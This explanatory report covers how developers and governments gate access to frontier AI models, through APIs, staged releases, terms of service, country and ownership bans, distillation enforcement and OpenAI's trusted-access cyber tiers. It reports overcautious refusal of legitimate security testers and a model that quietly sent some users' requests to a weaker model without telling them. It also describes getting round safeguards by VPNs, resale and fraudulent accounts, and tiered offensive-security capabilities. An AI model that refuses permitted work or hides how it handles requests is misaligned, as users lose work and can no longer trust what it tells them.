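# How governments and companies control access to frontier AI systems

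## What it means to control access to a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the best-known examples, the large language models that power chatbots, coding tools and software agents. A model that can help a bank's engineers find a flaw in its software can also help a thief find it. Partly for that reason, developers seldom offer everything they have built to everyone. They decide who may use a model, when, for what purposes, and which version each user gets. Governments increasingly take part in those decisions or overrule them. Control of this kind, whether by companies or governments, can be called gatekeeping.

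Besides promoting safety, restricting access protects a developer's revenue and trade secrets, and a government may want to keep a capability from a rival state. OpenAI (2020) listed income as its first reason for keeping its GPT-3 language models on its own servers, and easier control of misuse as its third. Applicants who are refused access usually cannot tell which motive led to the refusal.

### Routes to a model, and who can close them

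A trained model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. Who can cut off a user's access depends mostly on whose computers hold that file.

Most people use a frontier model through an app, such as the Claude.ai website, where they type a request and read the reply. Businesses often use an API, which lets their own software send requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers. Companies build products on an API, giving access to people who may never learn whose model they are using. The developer can suspend one account or all of them, and a company that built a product on the API can also cut off its own users.

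A cloud reseller adds another company between the developer and the customer. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), offered customers two ways to reach Fable 5, an Anthropic model with extra safeguards for public use. Amazon Bedrock keeps the customer's data within AWS's infrastructure, while Claude Platform on AWS is Anthropic's own service, billed through AWS. Even on Bedrock, the model remains a third party's product and charges appear under that party's name, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* documentation. Either company can therefore end the service, and a government can pressure either one.

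The remaining route is to download the weights, which anyone may do if the model is open-weight. Whoever has the weights can run the model without the developer. The developer can decline to publish them and a website can delete its copy, but neither can stop someone who already has a copy from using it. Hardware is also a barrier. Solaiman (2023) points out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that ordinary consumer machines are unlikely to run the largest models.

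Anthropic's shutdown of two models on Friday 12 June 2026 showed how quickly a company can withdraw a hosted model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm Eastern time barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for selected organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* later explained that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. ABC News reported the shutdown soon after midnight in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

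Access can end this quickly because every request to a hosted model has to reach a server that the provider or its reseller controls. Once those servers stop accepting requests, use ends everywhere at once, including inside other products. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to search their internal tools and customer workflows for calls to the two models, since some software moves to a provider's newest model automatically. Access returned in stages. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own app and API on 1 July, while customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry had to wait longer.

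Nobody can recall weights that are already in circulation without finding and deleting every copy. Each holder has the whole model and can run it without contacting the developer. Developers worked out the implications over about four years, partly by reasoning and partly by accident.

### From GPT-2 to LLaMA, 2019 to 2023

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes this "staged release". OpenAI released the version with 124 million parameters (or weights) in February, the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the full model, with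 about 1.5 billion, in November. In the meantime, it shared the larger models with research partners at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, after long negotiations over legal terms.

The delay allowed time for study but did not give OpenAI control, because students in Munich and at Brown University independently rebuilt GPT-2, and the Brown group published its version. OpenAI's monitoring found discussion of misuse but very little actual misuse. The monitoring covered public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that state-backed groups are hard to observe, so the result does not show whether the delay prevented harm or there was little to prevent. OpenAI also chose which partners received early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed giving that choice to a neutral "staged release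 board", so that auditors who reported unflattering results would not fear losing early access.

OpenAI changed its method with GPT-3 in June 2020, keeping the weights and offering access through an API in private beta. Developers had to apply for access, and every application they built on the API had to pass a review before going live. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported the use, how open-ended and risky the application was, who its end users were and how the developer planned to handle misuse. A separate programme for academics drew tens of thousands of applicants but admitted very few at first. In September, OpenAI (2020) also licensed GPT-3 directly to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. The waiting list for the API lasted until November 2021, when OpenAI (2021) let developers in supported countries sign up directly, crediting better safeguards. It continued to review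 applications before launch.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this arrangement and set out a theory of it as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. Developers use technical and often bureaucratic controls to prevent users from doing harm with the system, or from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing it. Restrictions on use can be built into the software or into the procedures for accessing it. For example, a developer who does not want a language model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from its training data, or could vet applicants and reject those who plan to use it for diagnosis. Controls on modification protect these restrictions, because anyone with the weights can retrain a model to remove its safeguards.

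A model is both information and a tool. Shevlane compares access to the tool with a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building and that the owner can reprogram later. Sharing the information doesn't allow this kind of control, because a user with too little of it cannot run the model at all and a user with enough can do anything with the model. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that they thought might give offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but determined users could find substitutes online. By this standard, GPT-3 was an early case of structured access, while GPT-2 was only selective disclosure.

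An obvious objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that open release would not distribute this power either, because it lets people use the model without giving them a say in how others use it. The point about open release is sound but limited. The proposal for outside rule-setting depended on institutions that did not yet exist, and a year later Solaiman still found no standards body for release decisions.

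Meta's *Introducing LLaMA*, published on 24 February 2023, offered a family of language models under a noncommercial research licence, with access "on a case-by-case basis" for researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. Approved applicants received the weights themselves. Within days, CyberScoop reported, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread by torrent, a file-sharing method in which users pass pieces of a file to one another. Meta sent copyright takedown requests, which can get a file removed from websites but not from the computers of people who already have it.

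In a June 2023 US Senate letter, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved to use LLaMA, by what criteria, and whether it had considered offering an API instead. The senators acknowledged that open release lets outsiders find and fix faults, and that closed systems could entrench the largest firms. But they objected that Meta had released LLaMA with seemingly minimal protections and, as far as they could tell, without meaningfully assessing the risk first, even though wide distribution was foreseeable. Solaiman had already warned that gating a downloadable model is unreliable because researchers share within their circles, though she thought it still created some barrier. Hosted models can leak too. The weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered as a hosted service in 2022, leaked after 12 days.

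By 2026 access control had changed in two ways. Most developers who queued for GPT-3 eventually got access, whereas Anthropic sold one underlying model as two products and reserved the less restricted one for a chosen group. Governments had also begun to control access. The June order was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review, and Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations only after the government approved.

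### What is given, to whom, and with which safeguards

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, a position paper by Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), describes access in terms of model aspects, access styles and access groups. Model aspects are the components and information that a developer may share: weights, code, training data and outputs. An access style is access to one of these aspects with specific permissions or restrictions. Styles include sampling (sending requests and receiving outputs), inspecting, fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and modifying. Access groups are those given access, such as company staff, government safety institutes, outside auditors, industry partners, researchers and the general public.

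Access also depends on safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. Two customers who can both sample outputs through an API can still have different access, because one of them gets fewer refusals.

| Case | Group | What it received | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Four research partners | Larger models, or a secure interface for sampling them | Negotiated noncommercial agreement |
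| GPT-3, 2020 | Approved developers | Outputs, with some fine-tuning through the API | Review of each application; termination for harmful use |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Approved researchers | Weights | Noncommercial licence |
| Fable 5, 2026 | General public | Outputs | Strong safeguards, monitoring, 30-day data retention |
| Mythos 5, 2026 | Selected organisations | Outputs | Some safeguards lifted |

An older scheme, from Solaiman, places access on a single scale with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. The scale is handy, but Kembery and colleagues object that a spectrum suggests that uses grow in step with openness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* partly supports this objection. Drawing on working groups, interviews and a survey, it concluded that the risk of malicious use rises with access, while the risk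 of reinforcing bias goes up and down. These conclusions are based on expert judgment rather than counts of harm. In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed AI researchers and found that limits on access often held back their work, but that the kind of access they needed differed greatly between research areas. A developer could thus let an outside scientist examine a model's internal workings without handing over the model file.

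### Formal and informal gates

A formal gate is a restriction with rules published in advance, a named decision-maker, stated criteria and a way to appeal. An informal gate depends on a request, a relationship or an unpublished judgment. Many gates fall between the two. OpenAI's 2020 announcement, for instance, listed the questions its reviewers would ask but included no passing standard or way to appeal.

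A restriction can also have a formal legal basis but be applied informally. The order of June 2026 invoked export-control authority, but Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, and asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Developers had not held themselves to that standard. In 2024 Kembery and colleagues found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI contained no explicit criteria for which groups should get which kinds of access, and they urged companies to publish criteria for widening, withdrawing and withholding access. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) similarly called for standardised protocols for granting researchers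 structured access.

Four questions bring out how formal a gate is in practice. Who decides? By what criteria? With what notice and reasons? With what appeal?

A hypothetical nine-person firm in Tirana tests the computer networks of Albanian hospitals for weaknesses. The public version of a model keeps refusing the firm's requests because its filters cannot distinguish a tester from an intruder, so the firm applies for the version with looser safeguards. Three weeks later, it receives an unsigned, one-sentence email rejecting its application.

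The developer sent the email, but the decision may have been made by the cloud reseller the firm buys from, or by a government that asked the developer to keep foreign companies out. The reason is also unclear. If the developer is OpenAI, location alone is unlikely to explain the refusal, because OpenAI supports its API in Albania. The firm might have been refused because of its size, its ownership or an employee's nationality, but the owners cannot correct a problem that nobody has told them about. They had no warning and had already promised the work to a hospital. They can apply again with the same documents, but to contest the refusal they would first have to find out who made the decision.

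## Terms of service that exclude countries, owners and competitors

Like every customer of a hosted model, the firm in Tirana accepted terms of service before it sent its first request. Developers use these terms to exclude people because of where they are, who owns their company or what they plan to build. The terms block a customer only when the developer learns that the customer has broken them and closes the account.

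### From acceptance to appeal

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover the API, take effect when a business accepts them online or first uses the service, whichever is earlier. They incorporate several other documents, including a usage policy and a list of supported countries. Anthropic can change any of these documents, so a customer can become ineligible without doing anything differently. Changes usually take effect 30 days after Anthropic posts them, and it offers to email customers about changes to the country list.

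To enforce the terms, a developer needs evidence about who is using an account. An internet address gives a user's rough location, and a bank card shows its country of issue. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that connecting from an unsupported country may lead to a suspension and paying from one will lead to a block. These signals can mislead. Someone who connects during a trip abroad may keep getting an error message after returning home. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in China appear to be elsewhere.

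A request to a model doesn't show who owns the customer, so the developer has to check company records or ask. Anthropic's business customers must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and use of the service. Developers can also detect undeclared uses from patterns of activity, such as collecting answers in bulk to train another model. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, the company warns API customers when violations across their whole account reach certain thresholds.

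Anthropic can suspend a customer's access faster than it can end the contract, and the customer has less protection. To end a contract for a breach, Anthropic must describe the breach and allow 30 days to fix it. It can also end a contract without stating a cause on 30 days' notice. To suspend access, it needs only a reasonable belief that the customer, or one of the customer's users, is breaking the rules. It may also suspend a customer if serving them has become materially more expensive. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension, but it doesn't promise to warn the customer in advance or give reasons.

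OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) let the company close an individual user's account if it determines that the user broke the rules, that the law requires closure, or that the user's use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else". The terms do not require the risk to OpenAI to be a safety risk. OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service or anyone else, according to a passage of its usage policies quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

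Both companies accept appeals and decide them internally. OpenAI takes them through its support team. Anthropic has a form that users can reach only by logging in with the banned account, and it lets members of a suspended organisation request a review. Anthropic published totals for the second half of 2025 and updated them in July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
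|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | about 3% | about 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold, while appeals stayed at about 3.5% of bans. The low appeal rate is weak evidence that the bans were correct, because some people with a good case may give up and spammers with many accounts have little reason to appeal. Anthropic does not break down bans and appeals by reason, so the totals do not show how many users lost access because of their location.

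Some users say they never learned what they had done wrong. *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (ASI 启示录, 2026) collected complaints from Chinese-speaking developers. In one, Anthropic closed a developer's paid subscription on 3 October without warning, rejected the appeal with a general reference to its usage policy, and then said the decision was final. Another user reported being banned 15 minutes after signing up, before sending any messages. The article is openly hostile to Anthropic, and its anecdotes cannot show how common such cases are.

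A business that loses its appeal can take the dispute to arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case. Anthropic's terms require 45 days of informal negotiation first. The arbitrator sits in Dublin for customers from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and in San Francisco for everyone else, including a firm in Albania. Winning might not help the Tirana firm much. The terms exclude compensation for lost profits, cap most other claims at the previous 12 months' fees, and disclaim all liability for the consequences of a suspension, so the firm could not recover the value of a lost hospital contract.

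### Supported countries

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries where it supports its API, and any place not on it is unsupported. Its terms separately prohibit use in countries under a US embargo. The list includes Afghanistan and Algeria, which are not US allies, and omits China, which is not under a general US embargo, so neither alliances nor trade law fully explains it. Users cannot tell from the list whether a country is missing because of sanctions, local regulation or OpenAI's own judgment.

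For a long time developers in China used the API anyway, often through VPNs or intermediaries. In late June 2024, OpenAI emailed some of them to say that it would take additional measures from 9 July to block API traffic from unsupported places, according to Reuters and other news organisations. OpenAI was enforcing an existing rule more strictly, and it did not publicly explain the timing. Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, quickly offered to move the affected developers to their own models. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, said that its offering to eligible customers in China had not changed, so some Chinese businesses could still use the models.

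Resale is a common way around a country list. An intermediary opens an account in a supported country and passes on requests from people elsewhere, so the developer sees the intermediary's address and payment details but not those of the actual users. Anthropic forbids unapproved resale. OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 barred customers from buying, selling or transferring API keys, the codes that identify a paying account. ConductAtlas (2026) records that a newer version of the agreement took effect in January 2026.

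Enforcement is far from complete. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*, a Russian report on Anthropic's stock market listing documents, put the company's revenue from rule-breakers at $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion between January and September 2026, or 5% to 7% of its total revenue. The money came from unapproved resale and from use in countries such as Russia where Claude is not officially available. Anthropic said that finding and blocking these accounts takes time and that it keeps receiving payments until it blocks them. It tightened its checks in August and September, and many Russian account holders lost access in October.

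### Ownership

When terms of service restrict access only by country, a Chinese company can still buy access through a subsidiary in Singapore. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* barred organisations from using its services, wherever they operate, if their ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported jurisdiction. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported jurisdictions.

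The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* described the rule as covering countries that the United States classes as adversaries. Anthropic's wording is wider, because it refers to every place where the company does not permit its products. The rule also depends on control, with majority ownership given as one example. Suppose a company in Shanghai owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. The Shanghai company's economic share in the software firm is only 36%, but it can outvote the other shareholders at both levels. The announcement does not explain how Anthropic counts indirect stakes, but the control test would probably exclude the firm either way. It is less clear whether the rule excludes a firm whose largest investor is Chinese but holds only 30%.

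Anthropic's main argument is that Chinese law can require companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that a foreign subsidiary may be unable to resist such a demand even if its managers want to. This is why Anthropic considers who owns a customer as well as where the customer is located. Because the rule is based on who could put pressure on a customer rather than on what the customer does, it treats a subsidiary that makes accounting software the same as one that supplies an army.

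CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities* reports that an Anthropic executive estimated the exclusion's cost in revenue at the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with long experience in China, called the rule the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company. Cook expected its immediate effect to be modest because many Chinese groups were already choosing domestic models. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said he was not familiar with the case but that China opposes turning technology and trade into political weapons.

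### Competitors

Exclusions based on competition apply to American companies as much as to Chinese ones. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid using its models' output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and its *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same restriction. Users own the output they receive but agree not to use it for this purpose. Like any contract, the terms don't bind someone who never agreed to them, such as a stranger who finds the output on a public website.

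OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for business customers made exceptions. Customers could use output to adapt OpenAI's own models through its services, or to train models that mainly sort or classify data, as long as they did not distribute or sell those models.

Anthropic's restriction is broader. Its business customers may not use the service to build "a competing product or service", and training a competing model is only one example. Yet in the same contract, Anthropic invites customers to build products on the API, and a start-up that does so by using Claude to run a coding assistant is also competing with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. The terms contain no test for which products are acceptable, so in practice Anthropic decides whom to challenge.

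Google, Amazon and Microsoft are among Anthropic's largest rivals, yet they sell Claude with its approval. Alba, Torrence and Day (2026), in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*, found that sales through the three companies' cloud businesses brought in almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. In its filing for the stock market listing, Anthropic called the companies investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors. Being a competitor is therefore not enough to lose access, because a rival can be too useful to exclude.

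By June 2025, news organisations had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool, for around $3 billion. That month, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic had cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for several Claude models with less than five days' notice, although Windsurf had wanted to keep paying for it. Anthropic said it was prioritising lasting partnerships. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told a TechCrunch event that the company was short of computing power and that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

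Anthropic cut Windsurf's capacity because it expected OpenAI to buy the company, and neither side described the cut as a punishment for breaking the terms. The sale collapsed in July. Google hired Mohan, and another start-up, Cognition, bought what remained of Windsurf and announced that its users had full access to Claude again. Anthropic's current standard terms require it to give 30 days' notice before ending a contract without cause. Five days' notice was not necessarily a breach, because Windsurf lost capacity rather than its whole contract and may have had a separately negotiated agreement.

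On 1 August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had also cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude. According to Wired, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, and called this a direct violation of its terms. OpenAI said that testing other companies' models is standard in the industry, and called the decision disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

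The two accounts are compatible. Engineers can use a comparison to find where their own model is weak and then improve it, so the same test can be both an evaluation and a step in building a competing product. Although Anthropic's terms contain no exception for evaluation, the company said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. The concession was sensible, but it rested on a spokesperson's statement, and a smaller laboratory could not claim the same access as a right.

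### Distillation disputes

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. When a rival does it without permission, it can gain some of a model's abilities without paying for the original research.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It made larger accusations in September. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic* reported that the company had stopped campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic attributed the largest campaign to people linked to Alibaba, and reported more than 151 million exchanges from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts between May and July. The article does not make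 clear whether these figures cover Alibaba alone. Moonshot and DeepSeek had allegedly fed their own customers' live conversations, some containing sensitive information, into Claude and used its answers as training data.

The September figures average about 43,000 exchanges per account over three months, compared with fewer than 700 in the February case. Volume on the September scale helps a developer detect distillation because few ordinary customers come close to it, but it does not measure how much the exchanges improved the rival's model. Both sets of figures, and the links to particular companies, come from Anthropic. Süddeutsche Zeitung's report includes no reply from the accused developers. The foreign ministry's criticism in 2025 concerned the ownership rule, not distillation.

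WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* noted that only one case of misuse in the September report, a distillation campaign, involved Anthropic's newest models, those of the Fable or Mythos class. Anthropic called it an "industrial-scale, covert campaign".

Developers rely on closing accounts and checking customers' identities because suing for breach of contract is of little use against someone who signed up under a false name. Anthropic began testing identity checks on some users in April 2026. According to *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), from 8 July it could ask personal account holders for photo identification and a selfie if it suspected abuse or underage use. The checks came after the February accusations, but Anthropic did not present them as a response to distillation alone. A copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13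 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* lists their purposes as preventing abuse, enforcing its policies and meeting legal obligations. Business and API customers were exempt, though they still had to verify their identity on request.

In *Cut Off*, Leicht predicted that fear of distillation would lead to heavier identity checks, narrower default access and more conditions based on geopolitics. Leicht's explanation is that a developer cannot easily recover its research costs if a rival can copy a model within six months, and that politicians worried about China are ready to listen to that complaint. Leicht also reported that many employees of frontier laboratories consider distillation a technical problem that better monitoring could solve. If they are right, a developer could stop most distillation by watching for unusual use, without excluding whole countries.

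### Security reasons and commercial reasons

The usual defence of these exclusions is that a private company may choose its customers. This defence is strong in the dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI, because OpenAI had its own frontier models and few people would expect a company to help its closest rival prepare a competing product. The same freedom lets developers refuse military uses they object to. That freedom has limits, some of them in competition law, and the defence is less persuasive when a customer has few comparable suppliers.

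Another complaint is that companies describe commercial exclusions as security measures, which makes the exclusions harder to question. Anthropic's ownership announcement partly supports this. In addition to the danger of helping foreign militaries, Anthropic warns that Chinese-controlled firms could use distillation to "compete globally with trusted technology companies" based in the United States and allied countries, a group that includes Anthropic itself. But the company gave up substantial revenue from existing customers, and a purely commercial rule could have targeted only AI developers. The security argument explains why the rule covers ordinary businesses with Chinese parent companies, but it cannot explain a ban on training competing models that applies equally to US start-ups.

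In June 2026, Anthropic cited both competitors and foreign adversaries to justify a single restriction. When it released Fable 5, it disclosed in a 319-page safety document that the product would pass some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without telling users. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that researchers objected to both the restriction and its concealment. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if the aim was to slow AI's self-improvement, the laboratory with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Anthropic defended the restriction by citing its ban on building competing systems, which it called standard in the industry. It also said it wanted to stop foreign adversaries from eroding the American lead in chips and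 the software that runs them.

The restriction also affected American researchers, who are not foreign adversaries. Anthropic could reasonably answer that it could not reliably tell American users from foreign ones, the same problem that led it to shut down Fable 5 that week. But a filter that restricts domestic rivals along with adversaries protects Anthropic's business, whatever the motive. Within two days of the release, the company apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible by showing users when a request went to the weaker model and giving API customers a reason for each refusal. If that reason is only that the request concerned frontier AI development, a researcher still cannot tell whether Anthropic was worried about national security or competition.

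## Identity checks and graded access for sensitive work

The firm in Tirana kept getting refusals because public models' filters often cannot distinguish security testers from intruders. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, August 2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

Under trusted access, a developer tries to tell users apart by checking who they are. It keeps strict safeguards for the public and loosens them for people who pass the check. OpenAI launched such a programme for computer security on 5 February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

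### From a blocked request to a looser model

OpenAI uses system-level safeguards outside the model to screen security requests. These can block a request, slow it down or send it to a different model. The model itself may also decline a request because of its training. OpenAI can switch off the outside safeguards for an approved user, but it has to train a model further to change what that model declines. The company therefore offers approved users looser settings on its ordinary models and, at the higher levels, separate models trained for security work.

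Users have to apply for access, and OpenAI has separate routes for individuals, businesses and governments. An individual must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, protect the account with a physical security key and then pass an identity check. In a business, any employee can start an application, but an administrator has to submit it. Reviewers may ask about the organisation, its security skills and the work it plans to do.

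OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor concerns the applicant's usefulness rather than the danger they pose, so a company whose software runs on millions of computers can meet it more easily than the nine-person firm in Tirana. A large contract does not guarantee approval.

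After approval, an administrator must still turn on the looser safeguards for particular employees or software projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users must also switch them on before sending a request. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers. The Tirana firm could use the model to test a hospital's network with the hospital's consent, but it could not build the model into a product for hospitals to run themselves.

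OpenAI also monitors what approved users do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) described monitoring on GPT-6 Cyber, the newest model in the programme, for actions that go beyond the user's authorisation. OpenAI can also withdraw access, for example when an individual's account no longer has a qualifying security key. To regain it, the user must fix the problem, repeat the identity check and go through another review.

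### Tiers and models

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026) announced higher tiers for the programme and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. The model could also help analysts look for malware and weaknesses in a program without its source code. OpenAI first gave it to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. The company warned that it might restrict access for customers who use zero data retention, a setting under which it keeps no copy of their requests, because it could see less of what they were doing.

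OpenAI then released GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May for defenders of critical infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the model was meant to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable. Its successors were also better at some tasks. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, released in August, to find unknown flaws and combine several into one attack. In November it rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk on its own scale, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

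The programme now operates under the name of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) set up two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue loosens general-purpose models for everyday defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds the specialised models for tasks such as authorised break-in tests. OpenAI initially described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations. By late November individuals could apply only for Blue, although some held Red as an exception. OpenAI then listed these combinations:

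| Model | Not approved | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
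| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only; leaves the API on 1 February 2027 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

People with only Blue approval get looser safeguards on older models but the same safeguards as the public on the newest ones. OpenAI says it is working to extend the looser settings on GPT-6 Astra to Blue. Some security researchers say Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. How much this matters depends on whether open-weight models are good enough for those attacks.

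OpenAI has published only rough enrolment figures, which don't show how many people applied. In April it said it was scaling up to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but didn't give a count of current members. By September thousands of defenders were using Daybreak across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026).

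### One request at three levels

OpenAI illustrated the tiers in May with a real flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-55182, can let an attacker run commands on someone else's server. In the example, a defender asks for a working demonstration of the attack to test a repair.

At the default level, GPT-5.5 produces a warning about possible security risk or declines to write the attack. It may offer safer help, such as a scanner that finds vulnerable versions or rules for spotting the attack in server logs. For a verified user, the same model writes the attack, a deliberately vulnerable server to run it on, and instructions. The defender can then run the attack before and after the repair to see whether the repair stops it.

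The defender next asks the model to try the attack on a live website, using a harmless command that reports which operating system the server runs. GPT-5.5 declines this even for a verified user and suggests checks that do not involve breaking in. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive level at the time, builds a tool that looks for weak points on the named site, attempts the attack and records the result. In OpenAI's example, the model tried the tool on a local test server and broke in.

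Nothing in that second request proves that the user has permission to attack the site. OpenAI relies on its earlier vetting, the user's promise to stay within the law, and monitoring.

For security testing, a reviewer can check whether a website's owner has agreed to the test. OpenAI has extended trusted access to biology with GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research, where checks are harder because a virus has no owner who can consent to an experiment. Reviewers have to look at other evidence, such as the applicant's institution, its laboratory safety and the purpose of the work. The effects of a mistake may also last longer, because nobody can protect people against a newly designed pathogen in the way a software company can repair a flaw once an attack becomes known.

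OpenAI tested its security tiers on a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing login systems and gaining extra privileges on a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Blue made almost no difference because it removes the outer filter but does not change the model's training. The test did not cover the everyday defensive work for which OpenAI recommends Blue. But an independent researcher who specialises in advanced attacks would gain little from Blue, the only tier open to individual applicants.

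### What stays blocked, and how accounts are protected

In May OpenAI said its safeguards for approved users would still block the theft of login details, hiding from detection, keeping access to a hacked system, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems. Red can also refuse requests from approved users, and GPT-6 Cyber limits requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure.

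The boundary has moved as OpenAI has trained more permissive models. In August, OpenAI published an example in which GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write a tool that GPT-5.5-Cyber had refused to write. The tool gets past the password store on a Mac and decrypts Chrome's cookies. Cookies can keep a person logged in to a website, so a thief could use such a tool to take over accounts. OpenAI forbids that use, but the same code could work on a stranger's computer as well as on the tester's own.

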